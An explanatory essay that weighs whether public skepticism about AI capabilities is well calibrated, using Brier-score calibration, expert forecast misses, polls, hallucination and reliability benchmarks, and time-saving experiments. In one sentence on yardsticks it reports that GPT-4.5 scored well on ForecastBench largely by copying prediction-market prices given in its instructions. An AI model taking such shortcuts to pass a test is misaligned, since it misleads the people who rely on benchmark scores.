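# Whether Public Skepticism About AI Capabilities Is Well Calibrated

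## What calibration means and how public beliefs are measured

Public skepticism about artificial intelligence (AI) is the belief, common among people without expertise in the field, that AI systems can do less, or are improving more slowly, than the companies building them say. Judging whether this belief is well calibrated means comparing how often the things people doubt come true with how sure people were when they doubted them. Weather forecasters worked out the basic method in the middle of the twentieth century, and they could check their forecasts against the weather every day. AI offers far fewer checkable forecasts, and most of the evidence about public opinion comes from polls in which respondents didn't state probabilities.

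### Three meanings of "overhyped"

A person who calls AI overhyped may mean that today's systems are weak, that they will improve slowly, or that their effects on the economy and daily life will be small. People can hold one of these views without holding the others. Someone can find current chatbots unreliable but expect excellent ones in five years, or admire today's models but expect little further progress. An economist can expect very capable AI by 2030 but little change in economic growth, because firms take a long time to reorganize around a new technology.

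Many economists seem to expect substantial progress in AI but only modestly faster economic growth. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked separate questions about AI's abilities and its effects. They surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). Respondents divided their probability among slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person five days. Economists on average gave a 61.4% probability to moderate or rapid progress, but their median forecast of annual US growth was 2.5%, not far above the 2.0% typical of official and private medium-run forecasts. Even if the rapid scenario came true, they expected growth of only 3.5%.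 Karger and colleagues found that the experts' disagreement about the long run was mostly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon such AI would arrive.

The claims are separable, but evidence for one can bear on another. Karger and colleagues summarize a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to growth in total factor productivity (output per unit of labor and capital combined). His estimate is low partly because AI cannot yet reliably do many of the tasks exposed to it. Better models would weaken that part of his argument, but not his other point that many of those tasks are worth little.

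The public also doubts some claims about AI while accepting others. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March poll of 1,397 US adults, 76% trusted AI-generated information only some of the time or hardly ever, and 70% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Those shares add up to 146%, so at least 46% of respondents must hold both views. It would be a mistake to call these people "AI skeptics" without saying which claim they doubt.

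Skepticism about AI can also be financial. In a February poll, YouGov (2026) found that most Americans think companies are investing too much in AI. That view could be right even if AI did everything its makers promise.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is calibrated if events they give an 80% probability happen about 80% of the time, and likewise for every other probability they use. Calibration is therefore a property of a set of forecasts, not of any single forecast.

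The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. For each forecast, take the stated probability *p*, subtract the outcome *o* (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), and square the result. The score is the average of these squares:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

A Brier score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a person who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Because errors are squared, you get the best expected score by reporting what you believe. If you believe an event is 70% likely, saying 70% gives you an expected score of 0.21, while saying 90% gives you 0.25. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) states the general rule that any departure from your best estimate makes your expected score worse.

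ForecastBench is an ongoing test in which AI models and people predict real events. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best AI model. By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. These scores are adjusted for difficulty, because otherwise a forecaster could look good just by getting easy questions.

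The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the score splits into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- **Reliability** is the calibration error. Group the forecasts by stated probability, take the gap between that probability and the share of events that happened in each group, square it, and average over all forecasts. Despite the name, lower is better.
- **Resolution** is the extent to which the forecaster told likely events from unlikely ones. It is the average squared gap between each group's share of events and the overall share. Higher is better.
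- **Uncertainty** depends only on the questions. If a share *b* of all the events happened (the base rate), it equals b × (1 − b), which is largest when half of them happened.

*An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) sets out the split in two steps. The first separates the calibration error from the variation in outcomes among events with the same forecast. The second uses the law of total variance to write that variation as uncertainty minus resolution.

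In a hypothetical example, Ana answers ten yes-or-no questions about whether particular AI milestones will happen, and five of the milestones do. She gives an 80% chance to five milestones, four of which happen, and a 20% chance to the other five, one of which happens. Her squared error is 0.04 for each of the eight outcomes she thought more likely than not and 0.64 for each of the other two. The errors total 1.6, and dividing by ten gives a Brier score of 0.16. Three other people answer the same questions.

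| Forecaster | Ana's likely five (4 happened) | Ana's unlikely five (1 happened) | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 20% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Ben | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Cleo | 50% | 10% | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Dan | 10% | 10% | 0.16 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.41 |

Ben always states the base rate, so he is perfectly calibrated, but his forecasts don't help anyone tell which milestones are coming. Cleo is a skeptic whose numbers are all too low, so she is miscalibrated, but she does better than Ben because she knows which milestones are closer. Dan dismisses every milestone and does worst. Public skepticism about AI could resemble Cleo's or Dan's, and the remedy would differ, because Cleo needs to raise her numbers while Dan needs to learn about the subject. Real forecasters of AI can't do what Ben did, because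 nobody knows the base rate for a new technology until the results are in.

People can improve on one part of the score without improving on the other. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged how likely pictured white blood cells were to be cancerous. At first, almost half of their answers were 10% or lower or 90% or higher, although they sorted only about 70% of the cells correctly. One group then practiced with an accurate AI model that expressed its predictions cautiously. When they later worked alone, their average reliability term had fallen from 0.063 to 0.041. They had mostly learned to be less sure, since their resolution showed no clear gain over that of groups who had seen confident predictions or only labels.

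### How much a surprise proves

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on long-term risks with 169 experts and superforecasters. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the superforecasters gave a 2.3% probability to AI achieving gold-medal performance on the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. A single event can prove a forecast wrong only if the forecast was exactly 0% or 100%. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 2.3% probability, about one in 43 of them should happen, and this may have been one of those.

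The surprising result is still some evidence about whom to trust next time. A forecaster who had said 50% would have given it about 22 times the probability that the superforecasters did, so anyone choosing between them should lean toward that forecaster. But this only ranks two forecasters on one question, which is a weaker finding than miscalibration.

Several surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence than one. The superforecasters also gave chances of only 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the scores that AI models reached on three benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. If these three results and the Olympiad result were independent, a calibrated forecaster would see all four happen about once in 32,000 tries. But better language models raise the chances of all four, so a single misjudgment about the pace of progress could have produced every surprise. If the Olympiad result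 guaranteed the other three, the chance of all four would be 2.3%, or 1 in 43. The right figure lies somewhere between those two, and nobody knows where. The case against the forecasters is therefore stronger than it was with one event, but much weaker than four independent failures would make it.

Participants in the same tournament were too optimistic about climate technology, so a general habit of underrating new technology cannot explain their errors on AI.

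Surprising outcomes picked out by a critic are also poor evidence of miscalibration. A calibrated forecaster who gave a 10% chance to each of 38 events, the number of resolved questions in the tournament, would expect about four of them to happen. A critic who collected only those four could make the forecaster look inaccurate. Estimating one person's miscalibration often takes 100 or more judgments, as *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* notes. Hardly any member of the public has made 100 checkable predictions about AI, so claims about public calibration are in practice claims about pooled answers.

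### What each kind of survey question can show

Most polls about AI record attitudes. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of 2,140 US adults surveyed in September 2026 thought AI was developing too quickly, and 8% too slowly. The answer "too quickly" mixes a belief about speed with a preference about it. Someone who expects modest progress but wants none could give this answer, and so could someone who expects superhuman AI next year. Questions about trust have a similar problem. Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Americans trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, but the others may distrust the companies rather than the technology.

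A Quinnipiac University poll question comes closer to measuring calibration. It asked whether AI was moving faster than people had expected, and 51% said faster, 8% said slower and 38% said about as fast. By their own account, far more Americans had underestimated the pace than had overestimated it. The poll doesn't measure how far off they were, but it is decent evidence of the direction of the error, even though people remember their old expectations poorly and had not written them down.

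Comparison questions have a different weakness. YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump* asked 1,110 adult citizens in July 2026 whether AI thinks better or worse than various people. For the average person, 33% said better and 29% said worse. The split was almost the same for the average college professor, 30% to 29%, which is hard to reconcile with any fixed idea of what "thinking" means. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to rate AI above Trump but less likely to rate it above most of the other figures, so some of these answers reflect opinions about Trump.

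When a comparison names a specific task, researchers can check it against a measurement and see whether the majority leans too low or too high. They cannot compute a Brier score, because respondents never said how sure they were. They also cannot read the 33% as a probability. The poll could produce that figure if a third of people were certain that AI thinks better and the rest were certain that it does not, or if everyone could barely decide.

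Only questions that ask for a probability, or for a number or date with a stated chance attached, can properly test calibration. The two main ways to ask about timing are to fix the year and ask for the probability, or to fix the probability and ask for the year. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public about whether AI could have experiences, used both. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey run by the Forecasting Research Institute, puts such questions to experts, superforecasters and the US public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 LEAP asked about the longest software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year, so the answers can be checked in January 2027.

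Good questions of this kind are hard to write. One LEAP question asked what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of AI progress. The average expert's answer was 23%, and the first version of the report presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, showed why that does not follow. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress is 23% likely, and expects the panel to choose "rapid" 90% of the time if it happens and 20% of the time if it doesn't. That expert should put the chance of a "rapid" verdict at 36%. The predicted share of votes, which the question asked for, is different from both the chance of rapid progress and the chance of a "rapid" verdict. The Institute corrected its wording but defended the design on the grounds that people may still disagree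 in 2030 about which scenario came true, and a vote gives researchers a result to score forecasts against. titotal accepted that and suggested also asking experts directly how likely rapid progress is, which seems right.

Another critique, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objects that even the slowest of the three scenarios includes substantial progress, which may pull everyone's answers upward. Karger and colleagues used very similar scenarios, so the economists' 61.4% is open to the same doubt. The critique also cites two surveys in which wording greatly changed the answers. In one, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percent, and 1 in 15 million when they answered as "1 in X" and were shown examples of rare events. In the other, AI researchers' median date for very advanced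 AI differed by 69 years depending on whether the question used the word "tasks" or "occupations" to describe what would be automated. A LEAP author replied that the extinction case is mainly a problem of measuring tiny probabilities, and that LEAP is running its own tests of framing.

Economists long avoided collecting people's expectations. *Survey Measurement of Probabilistic Macroeconomic Expectations* reviews how the practice revived and also covers doubts about whether people hold well-defined probabilities at all. Some respondents say 50% when they mean they have no idea. A bad score on AI questions may therefore reflect discomfort with percentages as much as any view of AI.

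### The yardsticks

Five kinds of evidence can stand on the other side of the comparison, and they do not always agree with one another.

Benchmarks are the most direct measure of what a model can do under test conditions, but a high score can come from a shortcut. For example, Bastani and colleagues found that on ForecastBench, GPT-4.5 had largely copied the prediction-market prices included in its instructions.

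A time horizon measures a model's ability by the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time the task takes a human. The best-known series covers software tasks, and the same lengths may not hold for nursing or plumbing.

Adoption data record what people do with AI, which is harder to fake than an opinion, but the figures depend heavily on definitions. Pew Research Center (2026) found that about half of US adults use chatbots and roughly a quarter do so daily, though it had changed its question since earlier surveys. In the February YouGov poll, 63% had used AI and 23% used it regularly. Use is also a poor guide to what AI can do, since people adopt mediocre tools that are convenient and miss good ones they have never heard of.

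Expert forecasts are the only standard for judging public beliefs about events that have not happened yet, but they are also beliefs and can change. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that in surveys of AI researchers, the median date for AI that matches people in every area shifted from 2061 to 2047. It leaves open whether the experts had learned something or were continuing an old habit of predicting that such AI was 15 to 25 years away.

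Only resolved predictions, meaning those whose date has passed, can settle whether beliefs are well calibrated. They accumulate slowly. Of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament, 38 have resolved so far, and the next group is due in 2030.

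## What people think AI can do today

Beliefs about what AI can do now are easier to check than forecasts, because nobody has to wait for the outcome. In a July 2026 poll, YouGov asked 1,110 Americans to compare AI with people. The respondents came from YouGov's opt-in panel, and YouGov weighted their answers by age, race, education, past vote and other traits to match the population. The margin of error is about 4 points.

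Of the respondents, 33% said AI thinks better than the average person, 29% said worse and 25% said about the same. AI's lead over the average computer programmer was 2 points, almost as small as its lead over professors. These gaps are all within sampling error, so the public is in effect evenly split. More respondents put AI above themselves than below. AI had larger leads over children, at 27 points over the average high school student, 40 over the elementary school student and 45 over the toddler. The lead over toddlers is surprisingly small. Some of the many respondents who didn't choose AI over a two-year-old presumably count curiosity or awareness, which no benchmark measures, as thinking.

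YouGov also asked whether AI is better or worse than people at three kinds of task. On questions that need factual knowledge, 44% said better and 18% said worse. On complex reasoning the split was 33% to 28%, and on creativity it was 25% to 37%. The margin of error on these gaps is about 6 points, so the gaps on factual knowledge and creativity are real, but the 5-point gap on reasoning could be due to chance.

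### Facts, reasoning and creativity

The public is probably right about factual knowledge. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by the firm Artificial Analysis, asks models hard questions about business, law, health, science, software and the humanities. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% correctly. The firm gives no human score, but a person who could answer two thirds of hard questions across all those fields would be remarkable.

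The test also measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of a partial answer or a refusal. This "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not fully correct. A model that answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, declines to answer 20 and gets 10 wrong has a rate of 10 out of 30, or 33%. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports rates of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, although Astra is second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a rate of 4%, and Gemini 4 Carbon 11%.

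A model can therefore answer more questions correctly and still be less safe to rely on. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which rewards right answers, penalizes wrong ones and ignores refusals. If that score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% of the questions right and about 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Fable is more useful for someone who will check the answers, but Carbon is the better choice for someone who won't.

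These rates have changed quickly. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that when it launched the test in November 2025, even the best models gave only slightly more right answers than wrong ones. OpenAI's rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, according to September figures from Artificial Analysis (2026). The 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from a later version of the test that leaves out the easiest questions, so the newer model may not be worse. People who learned in 2025 that chatbots confidently give wrong answers are now out of date about some leading models, though still right about others.

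Artificial Analysis calculates its 59% hallucination rate only from difficult questions that a model failed to get right, so the rate is much higher than a user would see across everyday questions. It is not the chance that a given chatbot answer is false. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra gave a much lower hallucination rate, which must measure something else. The post first put it at 4.2% and later the same day at 2%, as Fortune (2026) found by comparing archived copies.

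People are split nearly evenly on whether AI can reason, which looks too skeptical, at least for problems with definite answers. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. AI systems have also begun to prove conjectures that had been open for decades.

AI can look much worse at reasoning about work documents. A benchmark called GDP.pdf asks models to draw conclusions from 100 long professional documents, with evidence spread over text, tables, charts and footnotes. Artificial Analysis (2026) put the best score at 33.2% in September, and its *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) shows that it was still about 33% in November. But a model passes a task only if its answer meets every criterion, and each document has about 13. If a model met each criterion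 independently 92% of the time, it would pass about a third of the tasks. The low score could therefore come from answers that are mostly right but usually miss something.

Models also have trouble with vague requests. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but poor at working out what the user wanted. This description summarizes users' reactions and is not a measurement, but a respondent with the same experience could reasonably call AI worse than people at complex reasoning.

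Creative work has no correct answer to score against, so a fair test would show judges work by people and by AI without saying which is which. Artificial Analysis collects blind votes on interactive 3D scenes, but all the entrants are AI models, so the ranking doesn't show how they compare with human designers. There is some reason to think that people judge AI's creativity by its default style. In *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), the psychologist Zhicheng Lin argues that the bland "assistant voice" comes largely from product choices, such as settings that favor likely words and instructions that call for caution. Other settings give more varied writing. Lin also criticizes academic publishers whose policies state flatly that these models cannot replicate human creative thinking, because that treats creativity as something a system either has or lacks. A chatbot's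 dull writing is therefore weak evidence for public skepticism about AI's creativity, though that skepticism may still be correct.

The public's ranking of AI's abilities is wrong if it is meant to show how far people can rely on AI. Respondents favored AI most on facts, where several leading models still give wrong answers confidently, and were nearly undecided about reasoning, where models have done very well on some of the hardest tests available. But YouGov asked whether AI is better than people, and most people know very little law or pharmacology. AI's lead over an ordinary person could well be larger on facts than on reasoning, even if its factual answers need more checking. Settling this would require human scores on the same tests.

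### Best and dependable performance

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on tasks that look easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them, or naming the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. It measured both a model's best performance, which is what it can do at least once in several attempts, and its dependable performance, which is what it does every time.

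The test has 544 problems in 136 families, each made of one original problem and three close variants. Kelly and colleagues kept a problem only if at least one model in a panel of earlier systems had failed it and at least three of four people had solved the original. They gave every problem to 18 models six times and estimated how often a model would solve all four problems in a family on each of four tries, which takes 16 correct answers.

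| Model | Right on a single try | Right at least once in 16 | Right all 16 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 100% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 100% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 100% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |

The top five models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 85.8% when all 16 answers had to be right. Small differences on single tries grow quickly under this rule. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 points when all 16 answers had to be right. A small part of that gap comes from refusals, which count as failures. If refusals and cut-off answers counted as correct, Opus would score 67.4%.

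The best models' mistakes cluster on particular problems, which makes long runs of right answers more common. If mistakes fell at random, a model that was right 97% of the time would give 16 right answers in a row only about 61% of the time, and the best models do better than that. In an extreme case, GPT-6.2 Astra has a 97.5% chance of getting a problem right on all four tries, almost the same as on one try. Asking it the same question again hardly ever changes the result, though asking a slightly different version often does. Among the top 12 models, most of the families of four similar problems with any failure had only one problem that caused trouble. This makes errors hard to anticipate, since someone who has watched a model solve three versions of a puzzle would naturally trust it with the fourth.

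The results don't show that AI is less dependable than people. Working without calculators or other tools, the human raters solved 90.8% of the original problems that made it into the test, a smaller share than the best models solved on a single try. The selection also favored people, because the team removed problems that too many people missed and kept problems that earlier models had gotten wrong. Nobody gave people the 16-answer test. The 86% is also a poor guide to error rates in ordinary use, since Kelly and colleagues chose tasks that were likely to expose weaknesses.

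People and models also make different kinds of mistakes. About 73% of the models' wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction, and extra reasoning time helped much less with these than with text. On the wider pool of candidate problems, people did best on vision and worst on mathematical and algorithmic tasks, while models showed the opposite order. Logical deduction was the hardest category for people, but models almost always solved those problems. Because the winner depends on the task, an even split is a defensible answer to the question of who "thinks better".

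YouGov didn't tell respondents whether to judge AI by its best work or by what it does every time. News of a mathematical proof is evidence about its best work. The embarrassing failures that people share online are also a selected sample, and Humanity's First Exam began with a collection of such posts. People who know AI mainly from these posts will underrate how well it usually does. Quinnipiac's March poll asked about trust, which is closer to dependability. The guessing rates give decent support to the 76% who trust AI information only some of the time or hardly ever, but their caution is not the same as a low opinion of what AI can do.

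### What people think happens inside a chatbot

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a think tank, and the research firm Tavern Research asked 2,301 US adults how chatbots work. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), a reanalysis of their data published on the education researcher Punya Mishra's blog, found that 86% knew that chatbots write and answer questions with text. When a user asks something, 45% thought, the chatbot looks up the exact answer in a database. Only 28% chose the answer the survey counted as correct, that it guesses the next words from patterns it has learned. Another 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a person in the background writes each answer.

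The survey's correct answer is incomplete. Lin counts "just autocomplete" among the misconceptions, because training a model to predict words does not determine everything the finished product can do. Many products also search the web or a set of documents and feed what they find into the model, so a person who thinks chatbots look things up is partly right about some of them. The belief is also natural, since 60% of US adults read the AI summaries above search results, according to Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries*.

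Even so, taking the database idea literally leads to several errors. A database with no matching entry returns nothing, so someone who pictures one would expect a chatbot to decline to answer when it lacks the information. GPT-6.2 Astra gives a wrong answer in more than half of such cases on the hard questions of AA-Omniscience. A database also returns the same record however the user words the request, so the same person would not expect the failures on close variants in Humanity's First Exam. These two errors lead people to trust AI too much. A third leads them to underestimate it, because a chatbot that could only fetch existing text could not solve a new problem, and its apparent reasoning would have to be copied.

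That third error would produce the order in the YouGov poll, with AI ahead on facts, roughly level on reasoning and behind on creativity. This is only a guess, because the two surveys questioned different people almost a year apart, and nobody has compared each person's understanding of chatbots with their ratings of AI.

Much of the Searchlight survey's apparent finding that only 51% of Americans know that AI makes things up may reflect vocabulary, because the question was about the word "hallucination". In that survey, 21% took the word literally, choosing the answer that the AI creates images in its mind. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence*, asked 2,519 adults in October 2025 about the behavior in plain words. 74% agreed that a definitive answer from AI might still be wrong and 66% that AI may get a fact wrong, while 53% had seen it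 give a wrong answer that sounded real. Only 40% said they knew what people mean when they say AI is hallucinating.

Survey respondents tend to agree with the statements they are shown, which could inflate some of these figures. But Eom and colleagues also included the statement that AI connected to the internet will never make things up, and 68% disagreed while only 9% agreed. Most Americans seem to know that chatbots can be confidently wrong, even if they have a poor idea of why. This general knowledge may not help them much in judging a particular answer, since false answers can be just as fluent as true ones.

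### Heavy users and non-users

Many people who answer polls about AI have little experience of it. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop et al., 2026), a Pew survey of 5,119 adults from February, found that 51% do not use chatbots and only 18% are very or extremely confident in their ability to use one. Nearly half had heard a lot about AI, up from 26% in 2022. Asked what technology first comes to mind when they think of AI, about three in ten named chatbots and 8% named robots or science fiction. Some poll respondents may therefore be rating something quite different from the systems that benchmarks measure.

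In the YouGov poll, people who use AI a lot were more likely than those who rarely or never do to rate it above humans on facts, reasoning and creativity. The heavy users are probably closer to the truth about reasoning, since models do well on hard reasoning tests. Their higher opinion of AI on facts may be less useful if it leads them to check its answers less often.

Regular use doesn't seem to teach people how chatbots work. In the Searchlight data, 27% of regular users chose the answer about guessing the next words, compared with 28% of all respondents, and 44% of regular users chose the answer about a database. Asked what "hallucination" means, 49% of users and 52% of non-users answered correctly, a difference well within the margin of error. Regular users are about as likely as everyone else to believe the database answer, so that belief can't explain why heavy users rate AI more highly.

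Experience may have changed heavy users' minds, but people who already thought well of AI are also more likely to start using it. Party affiliation could account for some of the gap, because Republicans use AI more than Democrats do and rate it higher when comparing it with most of the public figures in the poll. A survey that followed the same people from before they first used a chatbot could separate these explanations.

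## How much time people think AI saves

In experiments, both ordinary adults and professional programmers have overestimated how much time AI saves them, and using it did little to correct their estimates.

### Expected and measured savings on simple tasks

In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran three preregistered experiments with a total of 2,691 participants, drawn from representative samples of US adults. The 24 tasks covered 12 common kinds of chatbot request, each in an easy and a harder version. Easy tasks included adding 27 and 56 or naming one Olympic medalist, and the harder versions involved adding seven numbers or naming five medalists. Every task took less than five minutes without AI.

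The second experiment compared predicted times with measured ones. One group of 600 people read descriptions of tasks and predicted how long each would take them alone and with AI help. A second group of 1,001 people did four tasks each while a hidden timer ran. Yu and colleagues randomly assigned people in this second group to work alone or to use GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, in a chat window on the same page. They used separate groups because people who had already seen a task would do it faster. This means the design can measure a population's average error but not any one person's. However, 307 people were in both groups.

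| | Predicted time | Measured time |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| Working with AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Time saved by AI | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

The measured time saving was not statistically significant. People were nearly right about how long they would take alone, but their predictions for working with AI were about half the real time and accounted for almost all of the error. They were less accurate on some kinds of task, and overestimated their unaided time on writing tasks by about 22 seconds.

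AI made people slower on the easy tasks, which took 70.2 seconds with it and 60.2 without. If the easy and harder versions counted equally, these figures imply that AI saved about 25 seconds on the harder ones. AI cut about 89 seconds from writing a five-sentence product review but added about 31 seconds to naming a medalist. Of the 24 tasks, six went faster with AI, five went slower, and 13 showed no clear difference.

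People expect to save less time with a human helper. Some members of the prediction group estimated how long they would take with help from another participant, whom the instructions described as highly intelligent. They expected to save only about 11 seconds.

Yu and colleagues divided the time with AI into writing the prompt, waiting for the response, and reading and using it. Prompting took 48.7 seconds on average, longer than people had predicted for the whole task. Dealing with the response took another 37.6 seconds. These add up to the full time, so any waiting must be included in one of them or be very short. Participants copied 41% of their prompts from the instructions, and those who did finished in about 66 seconds, compared with 102 for those who wrote their own. A tool that already has access to the text, such as one built into an email program, might therefore save more time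 than a separate chat window.

AI did make the tasks feel easier. On a 7-point scale of effort, people who worked alone gave an average rating of 2.36, and those with AI gave 1.74. People had predicted a larger drop, of 0.90 instead of 0.62. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, an earlier version of the research with 1,237 participants, also found less effort with AI and no difference in time. Giving a dull task to a chatbot may be sensible even if it saves no time.

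### Whether using AI corrects the mistake

In the first experiment, 498 people could use the chatbot or ignore it. They used it on 47% of tasks, while people in the prediction group had chosen AI for only 33%. For the task of finding another word for "enjoy", 54% used AI, while almost nobody in the prediction group had wanted to. Yu and colleagues conclude that people don't realize how much they use AI. The evidence for this is weaker than the timing results, because the prediction group said which method they would prefer, not which they would use. The chatbot was also right below the answer box, and one participant in the third experiment said, "I used AI because it was there."

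The third experiment, with 592 people, tested whether experience improves people's judgment. Some participants first did two tasks with AI, others did two alone, and a control group filled in a personality questionnaire. Everyone then did two easy tasks and could choose whether to use AI. Those who had started with AI used it on 44.5% of these tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. They also agreed less with the statement that working alone was faster. But people who chose AI took about 7 seconds longer, so experience with AI had made participants' judgment worse.

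The change in belief was small, about a third of a point on a 7-point scale, and participants generally still agreed that the easy tasks were faster to do alone. Yu and colleagues asked for these ratings after the last task, so some people may have been justifying a choice they had just made. The experiment also lasted only one session, and the effect could fade within a day. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about the opinions of heavy users in the YouGov poll, since using AI can raise people's opinion of it without making that opinion more accurate.

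Yu and colleagues point out that paid survey participants have little at stake and may behave differently at work. Participants also used the chatbot in different ways, and some used it only to check an answer they already had.

### METR's trial with experienced programmers

The research organization METR found a similar misjudgment in early 2025 among professionals using AI tools that are now well out of date. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 developers who had worked on large public software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks from those projects, averaging about two hours each, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed AI on 136 tasks and banned it on 110. When AI was allowed, the developers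 mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

The researchers also asked 34 economics experts and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result. The experts had a detailed description of the trial and could earn at least $50 for an accurate answer. The table applies each estimate to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| Estimate | Time with AI |
|---|---|
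| Economics experts' forecast | 61 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | 76 minutes |
| Developers' belief afterward | 80 minutes |
| Measured | 119 minutes |

The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterward believed it had done so by 20%, but AI had increased their time by 19%. The experts were even further off. The measurement is imprecise because there were only 16 developers, and the confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% more time. The true slowdown could have been tiny, but all of the average forecasts are far outside that range.

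The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longer, with correlations of about 0.6 between predicted and actual times. But like the people in Yu's experiments, they misjudged how much AI would help.

Screen recordings showed that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting and reviewing. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues found evidence that the size of the projects and how well the developers knew them contributed to the slowdown. They warned that AI could still save a lot of time on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

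People don't always overestimate the gain. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes an earlier trial in which freelancers using the coding assistant GitHub Copilot did a short, self-contained programming task 56% faster but estimated their gain at about 35%. But the trial's confidence interval for the speedup runs from 21% to 89%, so their estimate may have been about right.

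### Right answers that save no time

Overestimating the time AI saves is a different mistake from overestimating its ability. AI saves time only when prompting, waiting and checking together take less time than doing the job alone. For example, a chatbot may always add 27 and 56 correctly, but it saves no time for someone who can do the sum faster than they can type it. The same person can therefore overestimate how much AI helps with small chores and underestimate how much it helps with hard problems.

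Suppose a job takes an hour without AI, while prompting, waiting and checking take 25 minutes. If the AI's answer is unusable, the worker still has to spend the full hour. With a model that succeeds 90% of the time, the job takes 31 minutes on average. With one that succeeds 40% of the time, it takes 61 minutes, slightly longer than without AI.

Models at the time of the first METR trial were close to that position. The best could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, and automated tests overstate how much of that work is usable. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, who decide which changes go into a project, to review 296 AI-written code changes. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for how often they rejected changes written by humans. Some rejected changes broke other code or didn't fix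 the problem, while others only had poor style. METR doesn't treat this as a fixed limit on ability, because the models couldn't revise their work and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

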